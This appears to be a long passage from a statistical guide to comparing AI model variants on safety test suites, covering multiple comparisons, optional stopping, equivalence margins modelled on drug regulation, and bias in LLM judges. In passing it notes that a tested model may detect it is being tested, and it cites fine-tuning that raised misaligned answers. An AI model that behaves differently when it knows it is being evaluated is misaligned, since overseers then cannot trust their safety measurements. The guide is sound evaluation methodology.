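Pooling is stricter than Bonferroni when variants are nearly alike, but it hardly corrects at all when they differ a lot. This is reasonable because most of the observed differences are then real. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula. If the true rates follow the assumed distribution, at most 2.5% of the claimed directions will be wrong on average, whether there are 12 variants or 100.

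That guarantee concerns the share of claims that are wrong, while Bonferroni's concerns the chance of making even one wrong claim. The guarantee also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose eleven variants all have a true failure rate of 4% and the twelfth is broken and fails 30% of the time. The spread across the twelve is 7.5 points, *w* rises to 0.94, and a verdict requires only 2.03 standard errors. Because of the one broken variant, the developer has a 63% chance of a false alarm among the eleven identical ones, close to the 68% chance with no correction. A heavy-tailed distribution would again help somewhat.

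### Running the pairwise software 66 times

The method that started the debate does not pool results across classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues note that combining significance tests from many data sets requires a correction, but they compare their own classifiers two at a time without a correction and leave a joint model of many classifiers to future work. Their hierarchical model pools one pair's results across data sets but does not connect that pair with the other 65, so the ROPE is the only protection left against errors from many comparisons.

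How much it protects depends on the size of the suite. A false verdict of "practically different" requires the observed difference to clear the edge of the ROPE by 1.645 standard errors. If each pair of variants disagrees on 5% of items and the ROPE is one point either way, these are the chances of at least one such verdict among twelve identical variants, with a flat prior and the 95% rule:

| Items | Standard error of a difference | Any false verdict |
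|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 63% |
| 500 | 1.0 point | 25% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | under 2% |

The ROPE can replace a correction on a large benchmark, but on a small safety suite it is much too narrow compared with the noise to do so.

Someone who has only the pairwise software can raise the probability required for a verdict from 95% to 99.92%. This is the Bonferroni correction again, because under a flat prior these probabilities come from the same calculation as one-sided p-values. The correction also has a Bayesian justification, because ten verdicts that each have a 95% probability of being right could have as little as a 50% probability of all being right. A better option is to fit one model to all the variants, like the logistic model in the previous section. The developer can then calculate the share of posterior draws in which every published claim holds, which gives the joint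 probability.

### The best of twelve is probably overrated

A developer who picks the variant with the fewest failures is selecting partly for safety and partly for luck. Suppose again that all twelve variants have a true failure rate of 4%, and that their failures on 100 items are independent. The lowest failure count among them will average 1.2, which would make that variant look more than three times as safe as it is. The effect is smaller if the variants tend to fail on the same prompts, because their failure counts then rise and fall together.

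A flat prior does not correct for this. It keeps the order of the raw averages, as Hariri and colleagues proved, so the developer picks the same lucky winner. It also gives misleading probabilities. In two-thirds of such batches, the winner fails at most one item, and the flat prior then gives at least a 92% probability that the winner's failure rate is below 4%.

A prior that matches the real spread of failure rates does correct for it. This is the expected failure rate of a winner that failed one item in 100:

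| Prior | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 1.0% |
| Flat | 2.0% |
| Average 4%, standard deviation 3 points | 1.9% |
| Average 4%, standard deviation 1 point | 3.4% |

If true rates really have an average of 4% and a standard deviation of one point, then variants that fail one item in 100 have an average true rate of 3.4%, whether the developer tested one variant or picked the best of a thousand. Once the prior is known, the other variants' scores give no further information about the winner. But if the developer overestimates the spread, as in the third row, the estimate falls to 1.9% and most of the correction is lost.

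When every variant answers the same number of items, pooling also leaves their order unchanged, but it changes the score the developer should expect from the winner. A simpler remedy, which needs no prior, is to test the winner on new items and report only the score on those items.

Selecting among variants is riskier when a developer is certifying a release. Suppose eleven new variants are all worse than the current model by exactly the allowed margin. Each has a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 43%. A developer who releases whichever variant passes needs to correct for the number of comparisons or run a second test on that variant.

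### Why the posterior ignores the stopping rule

The same data can give different p-values depending on when the evaluator planned to stop. In the running example, four discordant items counted against the new variant and one against the current model. If the evaluator planned to stop after five discordant items, the one-sided exact p-value is 6/32, or 0.19. If the evaluator planned to continue until the first item counted against the current model, and that item came fifth, the p-value is the chance that the first four all go against the variant, which is 1/16, or 0.06.

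The posterior is the same under both plans. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, which for this sequence is φ⁴(1 − φ), where φ is the long-run share of discordant items that count against the variant. Because the decision to stop depends only on results the evaluator has already seen, it multiplies this probability by a factor that doesn't depend on φ and cancels when the posterior is normalized. With a uniform prior, the probability that the variant is worse is 89% under either plan.

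Yet an evaluator who keeps checking, and stops as soon as the posterior looks decisive, will raise more false alarms. With a flat prior, a 97.5% probability that one variant is worse corresponds to a difference of 1.96 standard errors. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, worked out how often two identical groups reach that level at least once:

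| Equally spaced checks | Any false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

With unlimited checks, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. The same happens when the true difference lies at the edge of the ROPE. If a developer keeps adding items until the analysis shows equivalence, a variant that is worse by exactly the margin will pass more often than the nominal 5% of the time.

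The two results are compatible because they average over different cases. The table describes pairs with no difference. Rouder (2014), in *Optional Stopping: No Problem for Bayesians*, drew the true hypothesis at random from the prior, stopped his simulated experiments whenever the evidence looked strong, and found that the posterior odds were still accurate. Among the experiments that stopped at odds of ten to one, the favoured hypothesis was true ten times as often as the other.

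De Heide and Grünwald (2021), in *Why Optional Stopping Can Be a Problem for Bayesians*, varied these simulations and showed that the accuracy can break down when the prior is chosen by convention and the true differences follow another distribution. This is the usual situation for a safety team with a flat prior. Differences between variants of one base model cluster near zero, but a flat prior gives equal weight to every difference across a huge range, so far more of the apparently decisive results will be flukes than the posterior implies.

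They describe priors that depend on the design of the experiment, such as the Jeffreys prior, as the most troublesome kind. For a fixed number of items, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), and after one failure in 100 items the expected failure rate is 1.5%. If the evaluator had instead planned to stop at the first failure, the Jeffreys prior would be different and the expected rate would be 1.0%, so the estimate depends on the stopping rule.

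### Stopping when the interval is narrow

Stopping when an estimate is precise is much safer than stopping when it is favourable. The Python package *optstop*, which the UK's AISI released in August 2026, stops based on precision. Pilditch (2026) explains in *Knowing When to Stop* that the package stops repeating an item once the credible interval for that item is narrower than a chosen width, and stops testing a model on a task once the interval for the whole task is narrow enough. The default for a task is a 97% interval, and the paper's main experiment used a width of five percentage points.

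That experiment had nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. Pilditch completed all the runs and recorded where the package would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. On the three pass/fail benchmarks, it would have skipped 59% to 84%. For two of those three, the test could not establish whether the shortened run's score was within two points of the full run's. A hierarchical model of all nine settings then classified every one as equivalent, but partly because it assumes that the undecided settings resemble the rest.

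In simulations with fixed numbers of items, 94% intervals from the package's pass/fail model contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and variation between items, and stresses that the package guarantees a narrow interval, not a given coverage. A more specific explanation that fits the numbers is that the interval describes the average over the items tested, while the simulation compared it with the rate in the wider population of items. Exactly half of the variance in this simulation came from which items were drawn, and a nominal 94% interval that leaves out half the variance should contain the true rate about 82% of the time. The package can therefore stop when it has estimated the score on these prompts precisely but the failure rate on similar prompts much less precisely. Pilditch gives no rate of wrong verdicts for comparisons between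 two models.

A safety evaluation that stops once its interval is narrow enough can end early after a lucky start, because pass/fail intervals are narrowest when few failures have appeared. With a flat prior and a limit of five points on the width of a 95% interval, a test of a model that fails 3% of items has a 17% chance of stopping after 58 items with no failures. As a safeguard, the package can multiply the width by five before comparing it with the limit. In a simulation with a success rate of about 0.65%, the package stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, compared with 910 runs and an estimate of 0.8% with it.

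But the safeguard applies only to scores below 1%, because Pilditch designed it to catch rare successes at difficult tasks. If an evaluator scores safe behaviour as 1, a model that rarely fails scores close to 100%, and the safeguard doesn't apply. The evaluator should therefore score unsafe behaviour as 1. The five-point limit is also too loose for ranking close variants, because the difference between two scores at that limit would be uncertain by about 3.5 points either way if their errors were independent.

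### Frequentist methods that allow early stopping

A frequentist who plans the checks in advance needs few extra items to correct for them. With five equally spaced checks, a threshold of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. This design, from Pocock (1977), raises the maximum number of items by about 23%, but a large difference will usually end the test well before that.

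If the timing of the checks isn't known in advance, the evaluator can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each new item, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value only at a single sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason, and can declare equivalence the first time an interval fits inside the ROPE, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

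An *e-value* is the counterpart of a confidence sequence for tests. It is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who updates the e-value after each item and rejects the null hypothesis when it reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however many times they look.

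For discordant items, one valid e-value is

*e* = 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ × *b*! *c*! / (*b* + *c* + 1)!,

which is 32 × 24/720, or 1.07, in the running example: practically no evidence. This is also the Bayes factor against equal failure rates under a uniform prior on φ. A Bayesian who stops only when that Bayes factor reaches 20 gets the frequentist guarantee for free, even if the prior is wrong. The posterior probabilities in the 95% rule don't have this property.

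Being free to stop at any time requires more data. If all the discordant items count against one variant, it takes eight of them to reach an e-value of 20, compared with six for the exact test. Kotawala calculated that continuous monitoring on MMLU-Pro requires 2.15 times as many questions to detect a gap reliably. One pair of neighbouring models, 1.88 points apart, would then need about 12,400 questions, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark. In the 40 comparisons of open models, the number of gaps too small for the benchmark to detect reliably rose from 11 to 14.

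Neither method corrects for the number of pairs, so an evaluator who makes 66 comparisons and wants to be able to stop at any time has to correct for both. With a Bonferroni correction, each pair needs an e-value of 66 × 20, or 1,320. Reaching that takes at least 15 discordant items, even if they all go against the same variant, and 100 prompts from this suite produced five.

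## How wide should the region of equivalence be, and who should set it?

Most of the equivalence verdicts so far have used a ROPE of one percentage point either side of zero. Corani and colleagues chose that width for classifier accuracy, calling it a sensible default while admitting that no limits are uniquely correct. They argue that a small lead in an experiment may give no advantage in practice, because new data differ from old or the training sample was biased.

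The argument works less well for failure rates. Real prompts also differ from test prompts, but that doesn't make a small rise in failures harmless, because the rise could be larger in practice than in the test. A one-point ROPE is also very wide when failures are rare. Models that fail 0.1% and 1% of the time are 0.9 points apart, so they count as practically equivalent, although the second fails ten times as often.

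Kaplan cites an experiment that produced such a rise. Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, and they gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. This almost tenfold rise falls well within the ROPE.

### Points, ratios and odds

If the current model fails at rate *p* and the new variant at rate *q*, an evaluator can state the change as a difference, *q* − *p*, as a ratio, *q*/*p*, or as an odds ratio, [*q*/(1 − *q*)]/[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The last column of the table assumes that every use resembles a test prompt.

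| Change in failure rate | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio | Extra failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 0.0009 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 10.1 | 9,000 |
| 3% to 6% | 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 30,000 |
| 40% to 41% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 10,000 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 200,000 |

The difference in failure rates is proportional to the number of extra failures, which is usually what matters to the people harmed. By that measure, going from 0.1% to 1% is about as bad as going from 40% to 41%. The ratio of the rates is a better sign that something has broken in the model's safety training, but a tenfold rise can mean nine extra failures per million uses or 9,000. The odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the rates when failures are rare, so it adds little, and when failures are common, people easily mistake it for that ratio.

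A sensible way to set the margin is to start from the number of extra failures that would be tolerable. If users send a million prompts like those in the suite each month, and at most 100 extra failures are tolerable, the margin is 0.01 percentage points. If they send only a thousand such prompts, the same 100 failures correspond to a margin of 10 percentage points. The tolerable number also depends on the harm, since 100 rude replies matter far less than 100 usable recipes for a pathogen. If one model's failure rate is many times the other's, that should still prompt an investigation, even when the extra failures are few.

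Strict margins require many test items. Ruling out a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 3,000 items even if the two models never disagreed.

### How drug regulators justify a margin

Drug companies face a similar problem when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that it is not worse by more than a set margin. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how to choose this margin in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

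The company first uses earlier trials to estimate the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, usually taking the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval. The FDA calls this M1. The company then decides how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose, which gives a smaller margin, M2. This second step is a clinical judgement, and the FDA expects a stricter margin when failure is irreversible, as with death.

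For example, streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, lowered the death rate after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. The FDA wanted any new drug of this type to keep at least half of that lower limit, so the results for reteplase had to rule out a rise in the death rate of 1.05 points. This margin is close to the default ROPE for classifiers, but it was based on evidence of the treatment's benefit.

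The FDA switched to ratios for later drugs of this type. Death rates were falling as general care improved, so the same proportional benefit saved fewer lives per hundred patients, and a fixed margin in percentage points would have become too generous. The tenecteplase trial had to rule out a death rate more than 1.14 times that of the existing drug. The upper limit of its interval was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug. For ximelagatran, a blood thinner, the ratio to rule out was 1.378 for strokes and other clots, and the drug failed because its interval reached 2.12.

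For a language model, the closest thing to a placebo is the same model without safety training. Suppose that model fails 1% of prompts and the current release fails 0.1%. Safety training then lowers the failure rate by 0.9 percentage points, so a variant that lost all of this protection would still be inside a one-point ROPE. Allowing a variant to lose half the protection would also be too lenient, because its failure rate could rise to 0.55%, more than five times the current rate. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also warns that a large benefit does not make a large loss of benefit acceptable.

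Testing a version of the model that has had no safety training also shows whether the suite can detect unsafe behavior. The FDA points out that two drugs may look alike because neither works. Two variants may likewise look alike because the prompts are too easy. If the version without safety training passes them too, equivalence between the variants means very little.

The FDA's 2016 guidance covers whether a drug works and explicitly excludes its safety. The European draft also covers safety comparisons, where the margin is the largest acceptable increase in the risk of a side effect. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives when clinical evidence is thin. It also tells companies not to choose an arbitrary margin just because their trial can achieve it. If no feasible trial can rule out a difference that matters, the company should say so.

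By that standard, the developer in the running example should admit that 100 prompts are too few to certify the new variant. The FDA is somewhat more pragmatic and acknowledges that companies often aim to preserve half the benefit partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials.

### A release rule with unequal losses

Once the margin is set, the developer must still decide how much risk of exceeding it to accept. Benavoli and colleagues assign the same loss to every wrong verdict in their loss table. Suppose instead that the loss is 20 for releasing a variant that is worse by more than the margin, 1 for withholding an acceptable variant, and 0 for a correct decision.

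If *p* is the posterior probability that the variant is worse by more than the margin, releasing it has an expected loss of 20*p*, and withholding it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The developer should release when

20*p* < 1 − *p*, which means *p* < 1/21, or about 4.8%.

In the running example with a one-point margin, *p* is 78% under the uniform prior. Releasing the variant has an expected loss of 15.6, compared with 0.22 for withholding it. Under the sceptical prior, *p* is 48%, and the expected losses are 9.6 for releasing and 0.52 for withholding. The developer should withhold the variant in both cases. Even with the sceptical prior, release would make sense only if releasing a worse variant were at most about 1.1 times as bad as withholding an acceptable one.

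A non-inferiority test at the 5% level gives almost the same rule. With a flat prior and enough data for the normal approximation, *p* equals the test's p-value, so the only difference is a threshold of 5% instead of 4.8%. Any significance level α corresponds to a ratio of losses:

(loss from releasing a worse variant)/(loss from withholding an acceptable one) = (1 − α)/α.

The ratio is 19 for a 5% test and 39 for the one-sided 2.5% test that the FDA normally requires, although it accepted 5% for reteplase and tenecteplase. In the earlier comparison of two variants on 2,000 items, the p-value against a one-point rise was 0.031, so the new variant would pass under the 20-to-1 rule and the 5% test, but not at the FDA's usual level. In the running example, the variant would need a margin of more than 7 points to pass with either the uniform prior or the non-inferiority test.

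The loss of 20 is the same whether the variant is slightly or far over the margin. A 4% chance that a variant is 2 points worse adds an expected 800 failures per million uses, and a 4% chance that it is 30 points worse adds 12,000, but the rule allows release in both cases. The loss for withholding a variant is also fixed at 1, even when the variant is much safer and withholding it leaves users with the more dangerous model. A developer who can estimate the harm from each failure should use losses that grow with the number of failures.

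### Small regressions add up

Suppose a model fails 3% of prompts, and each of the next ten releases is 0.8 percentage points worse than the one before. Every release is practically equivalent to its predecessor under a one-point ROPE, but the tenth fails 11% of prompts. Drug researchers call the same problem *biocreep*. Margins stated as ratios don't prevent it, since ten successive rises of 10% multiply the failure rate by 2.6.

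The chance of this happening depends on the test. If the developer releases whenever McNemar's exact test finds no significant difference on 100 prompts, and the models disagree on 5% of prompts, each 0.8-point regression has about a 99% chance of passing. With a non-inferiority test on 2,000 prompts and a one-point margin, the chance is about 11%, because the developer must show that the true rise is below one point, and 0.8 is close to that limit. But if a developer keeps submitting new variants, one will eventually pass.

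The most direct remedy is to compare every release with one fixed reference model. The first release in the chain would be 0.8 points worse than the reference and could pass, but the second would be 1.6 points worse, which is outside the margin. The evaluator needs a frozen copy of the reference, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

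A fixed reference makes the comparison noisier over time, because a new model shares fewer failures with an old one than with its immediate predecessor. If the share of discordant items doubles from 5% to 10%, the developer needs about twice as many items for the same precision.

A new release should become the reference only if it is demonstrably safer. A lower measured failure rate is not enough, since it may be luck. A developer could also limit the total rise in the failure rate, such as to one point a year, and subtract each release's estimated rise from that allowance, or set a ceiling on the failure rate itself. The FDA's method has a similar fixed reference point, because the company must justify the margin by the existing drug's benefit over a placebo, not just by its similarity to an earlier drug.

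### What a developer could choose after seeing the data

Benavoli and colleagues complain that there is no principled way to choose a significance level, but the width of the ROPE and the prior are also open to choice. For the running example, where the failure rate rose from 3% to 6%, the table shows how these choices affect the probability that the new variant is worse by more than the margin. Both informative priors are normal distributions centred on no change.

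| Margin | Flat prior | Prior with standard deviation of 1 point | Prior with standard deviation of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 87% | 50% | 23% |
| 1 point | 81% | 29% | 4.0% |
| 2 points | 67% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |
| 3 points | 50% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The 20-to-1 rule allows release in four of the twelve cells. A developer who wanted to ship the variant could keep the usual one-point margin, adopt the narrowest prior and report a 96% probability that the variant was acceptable. But that prior alone gives a 97.7% probability, so the rule would have allowed release without any testing.

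Frequentists also make choices that can change the result, such as which interval to use. With a margin of 7 points, the variant passes a non-inferiority test based on the ordinary paired interval, whose upper end is just below 6.7, but fails one based on the Bonett-Price interval. Luettgau and colleagues list the prior as a free choice in Bayesian analysis and the significance level as one in conventional tests.

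A developer can't pass a frequentist non-inferiority test without data. A regulator could get much the same protection from a Bayesian analysis by requiring a flat or pessimistic prior.

### What regulators ask of a Bayesian analysis

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft from January 2026, covers Bayesian analyses used as the main evidence for a drug. The company sets a rule for success in advance, usually of the form

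P(*d* > *a*) > *c*,

where *d* is the size of the drug's benefit, *a* the smallest benefit that counts and *c* the required probability. For a safety evaluation, the equivalent rule is that the rise in the failure rate must be below the margin with a probability of more than *c*. The 20-to-1 losses give a *c* of 20/21, or 95.2%.

The FDA describes several ways to choose these numbers. The company can choose *c* so that the rule has a one-sided false positive rate of 2.5%, as in a conventional trial. If the prior accurately reflects the earlier evidence, the company can instead interpret the posterior probability directly and decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. It can also choose the thresholds that minimise expected loss, as the release rule above does.

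Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to tying Bayesian rules to false positive rates. He argues that decision-makers need the probability that this drug works, not an error rate over many imaginary trials. His argument is persuasive for a developer making a private choice, but a limit on the error rate protects the public even when a company's prior is too optimistic.

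Whichever method the company uses, the FDA wants it to specify the prior in the trial protocol and justify it, with more justification if it borrows evidence from elsewhere. Where similar drugs have often failed, the FDA suggests sceptical priors, which make large benefits less probable. In a safety evaluation, the counterpart would be a prior that assigns a high probability to a rise in failures. A prior centred on no change, like the "sceptical" one in the running example, makes a large rise in failures less probable, which favours the developer.

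The company also simulates how often the planned analysis would reach the wrong conclusion, including under pessimistic assumptions. These simulations would quickly show the problem with the narrowest prior in the table. If a variant's true failure rate were 6% and the current model's were 3%, a developer using that prior, a one-point margin and 100 prompts would release the variant in about six evaluations out of ten.

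### Safeguards for safety evaluations

The simplest safeguard is to fix the suite, the margin, the prior or test, the threshold and the stopping rule before seeing any results. The FDA does not accept a finding of non-inferiority when the company set the margin after the trial's results were known. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing the margin later because a company can hardly prove that the data didn't influence the change. An AI developer has to fix these choices before anyone runs the variant on the suite's items, because a team that has tested checkpoints on the same suite throughout training already knows roughly which margin the final model will meet.

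Choices fixed in advance can still be lenient. A developer could commit to a 7-point margin months ahead and still certify a model that fails three times as often as the last one. The margin therefore needs a written justification based on expected harm, and ideally each suite should have its own margin.

The two drug regulators differ on whether other benefits can justify a wider margin. The FDA may accept one if a company has shown that the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. The European Medicines Agency doesn't let a company use expected advantages to justify a wider margin at the planning stage. The European position is safer for AI, because developers nearly always expect a new model to be more useful.

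Another safeguard is to publish results for several margins and priors, as in the table above, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a particular choice. Corani and colleagues recommend reporting results for several ROPE widths when the right width is unclear. The main analysis still has to be fixed in advance, or the developer could emphasise the most favourable result.

Publishing the item-level results lets outsiders use their own margins and priors. For a single pair of models tested once on each prompt, the four counts in the paired table are enough to repeat the running example's analyses. For a whole leaderboard, readers need a table showing which model failed which item, with labels for items that belong to the same scenario. If publishing the prompts would be dangerous or would let future models train on them, the developer can identify them by number instead.

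Who should choose the margin depends on what the comparison is for. A developer choosing privately among variants can set it alone. For certification, the developer should propose a margin, a prior and the losses, and someone who doesn't profit from the release should approve them before testing. The FDA handles informative priors similarly, and it warns companies to allow time to reach agreement.

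Setting the region's width will still require judgement. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the FDA had defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the agency's final guidance contained no new definition. Statistics can't determine how many extra failures people should accept in return for a better model, so the people exposed to those failures should have a say.

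## What if the scoring, the prompts or the test items are themselves unreliable?

A one-point margin is of little use if the scores can be wrong by two points. The intervals and posteriors in the earlier sections are calculated as if every recorded failure were real, and they cover only the chance error included in their formulas. In practice, a language model often classifies responses as failures, the evaluator tries only one wording of each prompt, and the tested model may detect that it is being tested.

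### High agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers who use a language model as a judge usually also have people score a sample of the answers. They then report a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If kappa is high, they run their tests on the judge's scores as though people had given them.

Arawjo simulated this practice with groups that did not truly differ and judges with various biases and amounts of noise. On rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call "almost perfect". The false positive rate fell back to the nominal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail scores, a higher kappa lowered the false positive rate, but at a kappa of 0.81 it was still about 37%.

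The likely reason is that random errors lower agreement but also make a test less likely to find anything. A judge that makes few random errors but has a slight, consistent preference for one group agrees closely with people. The test detects that preference, and collecting more items makes the problem worse.

Arawjo also demonstrates the problem on 860 real essays by students learning English, written on four topics. Trained raters' scores for all the essays did not differ significantly between topics (*p* = 0.47). Six language models also scored the essays, and their average agreed with the raters at a kappa of 0.66 on a random sample of 30 essays per topic. Yet the models' scores did differ significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06, which was enough to produce a false finding.

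A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In a constructed example, a new writing style improved feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's scores fell by 0.08 points because the judge gave longer text higher scores and the new style was shorter. A safety judge that misclassifies polite, cautious wording as a refusal could similarly hide a dangerous variant.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

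*Prediction-powered inference* uses human labels on a random sample of items to estimate the judge's bias, subtracts that bias, and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the correction. For two models that answer the same *N* items, of which people label *n*, the basic version is

corrected difference = judge's difference on all *N* items + average of (human difference − judge's difference) on the *n* labelled items.

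Its squared standard error is

V(human)/*N* + V(human − judge) × (1/*n* − 1/*N*),

where V(human) is the variance of the item-by-item differences as people would score them, and V(human − judge) is the variance of the judge's errors in those differences.

Suppose a current model and a new variant each answer 1,000 prompts. The judge marks only the variant as failing on 50 prompts and only the current model as failing on 30, so the variant looks 2 percentage points worse (*p* = 0.025). People then check both models' answers to 200 randomly chosen prompts. They agree with the judge on 396 of the 400 answers, for a kappa of 0.88. All four errors are long refusals by the variant that the judge counted as failures.

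The correction is −4/200, or −2 points, and the apparent difference disappears.

| Method | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 prompts | +2.0 points | +0.3 to +3.7 |
| Humans alone, 200 prompts | 0.0 | −3.4 to +3.4 |
| Judge corrected by humans | 0.0 | −2.3 to +2.3 |

The corrected result is about as precise as human labels on 430 prompts would be, so the judge is still worth using. Arawjo's software goes further and gives the judge's scores less weight when they are poor. The number of human labels that the corrected result is then worth is

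*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the labels worth roughly 1.5 times their number, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. In the essay study, the correction raised the *p*-value to 0.31. Over 300 different random samples of human labels, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

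The correction works only if the labelled items are a random sample and the evaluator has not used them to tune the judge. For paired comparisons, people also have to label both models' answers to the same prompts.

Arawjo suggests at least 30 labelled items per model, but this is far too few for a one-point margin. If the judge misses a failure by the new variant on one prompt in a hundred, there is a 74% chance that 30 labelled prompts will contain no such error. With 200 prompts the chance is still 13%. When people and the judge agree on every labelled item, the formula treats the judge as perfect. To correct for this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items per model on which the judge errs, once in each direction, much as the Bonett-Price interval adds two imaginary discordant items.

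If the judge errs as often as the one in the example, about 530 prompts would need human labels before a 90% interval could fit inside a one-point ROPE, no matter how many prompts the judge scores.

### Judge error in a Bayesian model

A Bayesian can treat the judge's error rates as further unknowns. If *p* is a model's true failure rate, *m* the share of failures the judge misses and *f* the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, then

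flagged rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The judge's scores alone cannot separate a model's true failure rate from the judge's errors. A flagged rate of 6% fits a true failure rate of 6% with a perfect judge, but it also fits a true rate of 3% with a judge that misses no failures and wrongly flags 3.1% of safe answers. Without human labels, the choice between these explanations depends on the prior. With labels, the probability that the difference between two models lies inside the ROPE can account for the uncertainty in the posteriors for the judge's miss rate *m* and false-flag rate *f*.

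The evaluator should also let the error rates differ between variants. In the example, people found that the judge had wrongly flagged 4 of the new variant's 192 safe answers and none of the current model's 192. A statistical model with one shared error rate would spread those four errors over both variants and leave the 2-point gap in place. Separate rates need more labels, though, because with a uniform prior, even zero errors in 192 answers gives an expected *f* of 0.5%, which is half of a one-point margin.

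Even if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, its errors shrink the measured difference between them to 1 − *m* − *f* times the true difference. In a check by Kaplan, a classifier labelled every correct medical answer safe but only 77% of known harmful answers harmful. With that classifier, a true rise of 1.25 points would appear as 0.96, just inside a one-point ROPE.

### Repeated runs

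More human labels do not reduce the randomness in the tested models' own answers. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang separated this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. If it were exactly half, averaging ten runs per question would cut the total standard error by nearly half. When two training runs that started from the same checkpoint were compared on software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about one-sixth of that from prediction noise, and averaging ten runs per bug would cut the total by about two-thirds.

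This is encouraging for close variants, since much of their disagreement may be chance that more runs would average out. But the balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the sampling settings. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, prediction noise dominated when the models sampled more randomly and data noise dominated when they sampled less randomly, while the total hardly changed. All of Wang's data concern whether answers are correct. Repeated runs would help much less on safety scenarios that a model nearly always or nearly never fails.

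Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one run per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. In the running example, where the average failure rate is 4.5%, the rule gives a standard error of 2.1 points, close to the 2.2 calculated from the discordant items.

### Other judges and other wordings

An evaluator who reports results from one judge and one wording of the judge's instructions usually wants them to hold for other reasonable choices. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much these choices matter. In one of his data sets, from the safety benchmark AILuminate, four models answered 36 prompts, and three judges scored 141 of the answers eight times under each of five wordings of the instructions.

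Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording. The wording itself contributed less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so honest intervals would be two to three times as wide. (Kaplan cites the shortfall as 40% to 60%.)

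These figures do not apply directly to a comparison of two variants. If one judge is stricter than another with every model, its strictness largely cancels when the same judge scores both variants. Any tendency to be stricter with one variant remains, and Messing does not estimate it. His corrected intervals also include the uncertainty from switching to other judges, so they are too wide for an evaluator who only wants a fixed panel's verdict.

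His data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, show why adding items can't solve the problem. With 100 matches, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all the judges and wordings reasonably often. With 2,000 matches, that fell to 78% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around one judge's opinion.

Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings for AILuminate would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. The extra judges and wordings would not remove a bias the judges share, as Arawjo found with a panel of six. Only human labels or known answers can reveal such a bias.

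An AI agent's score also depends on the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with 17 models and six such setups. The published intervals, which include only variation between repeated runs, do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Once he included variation between setups, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

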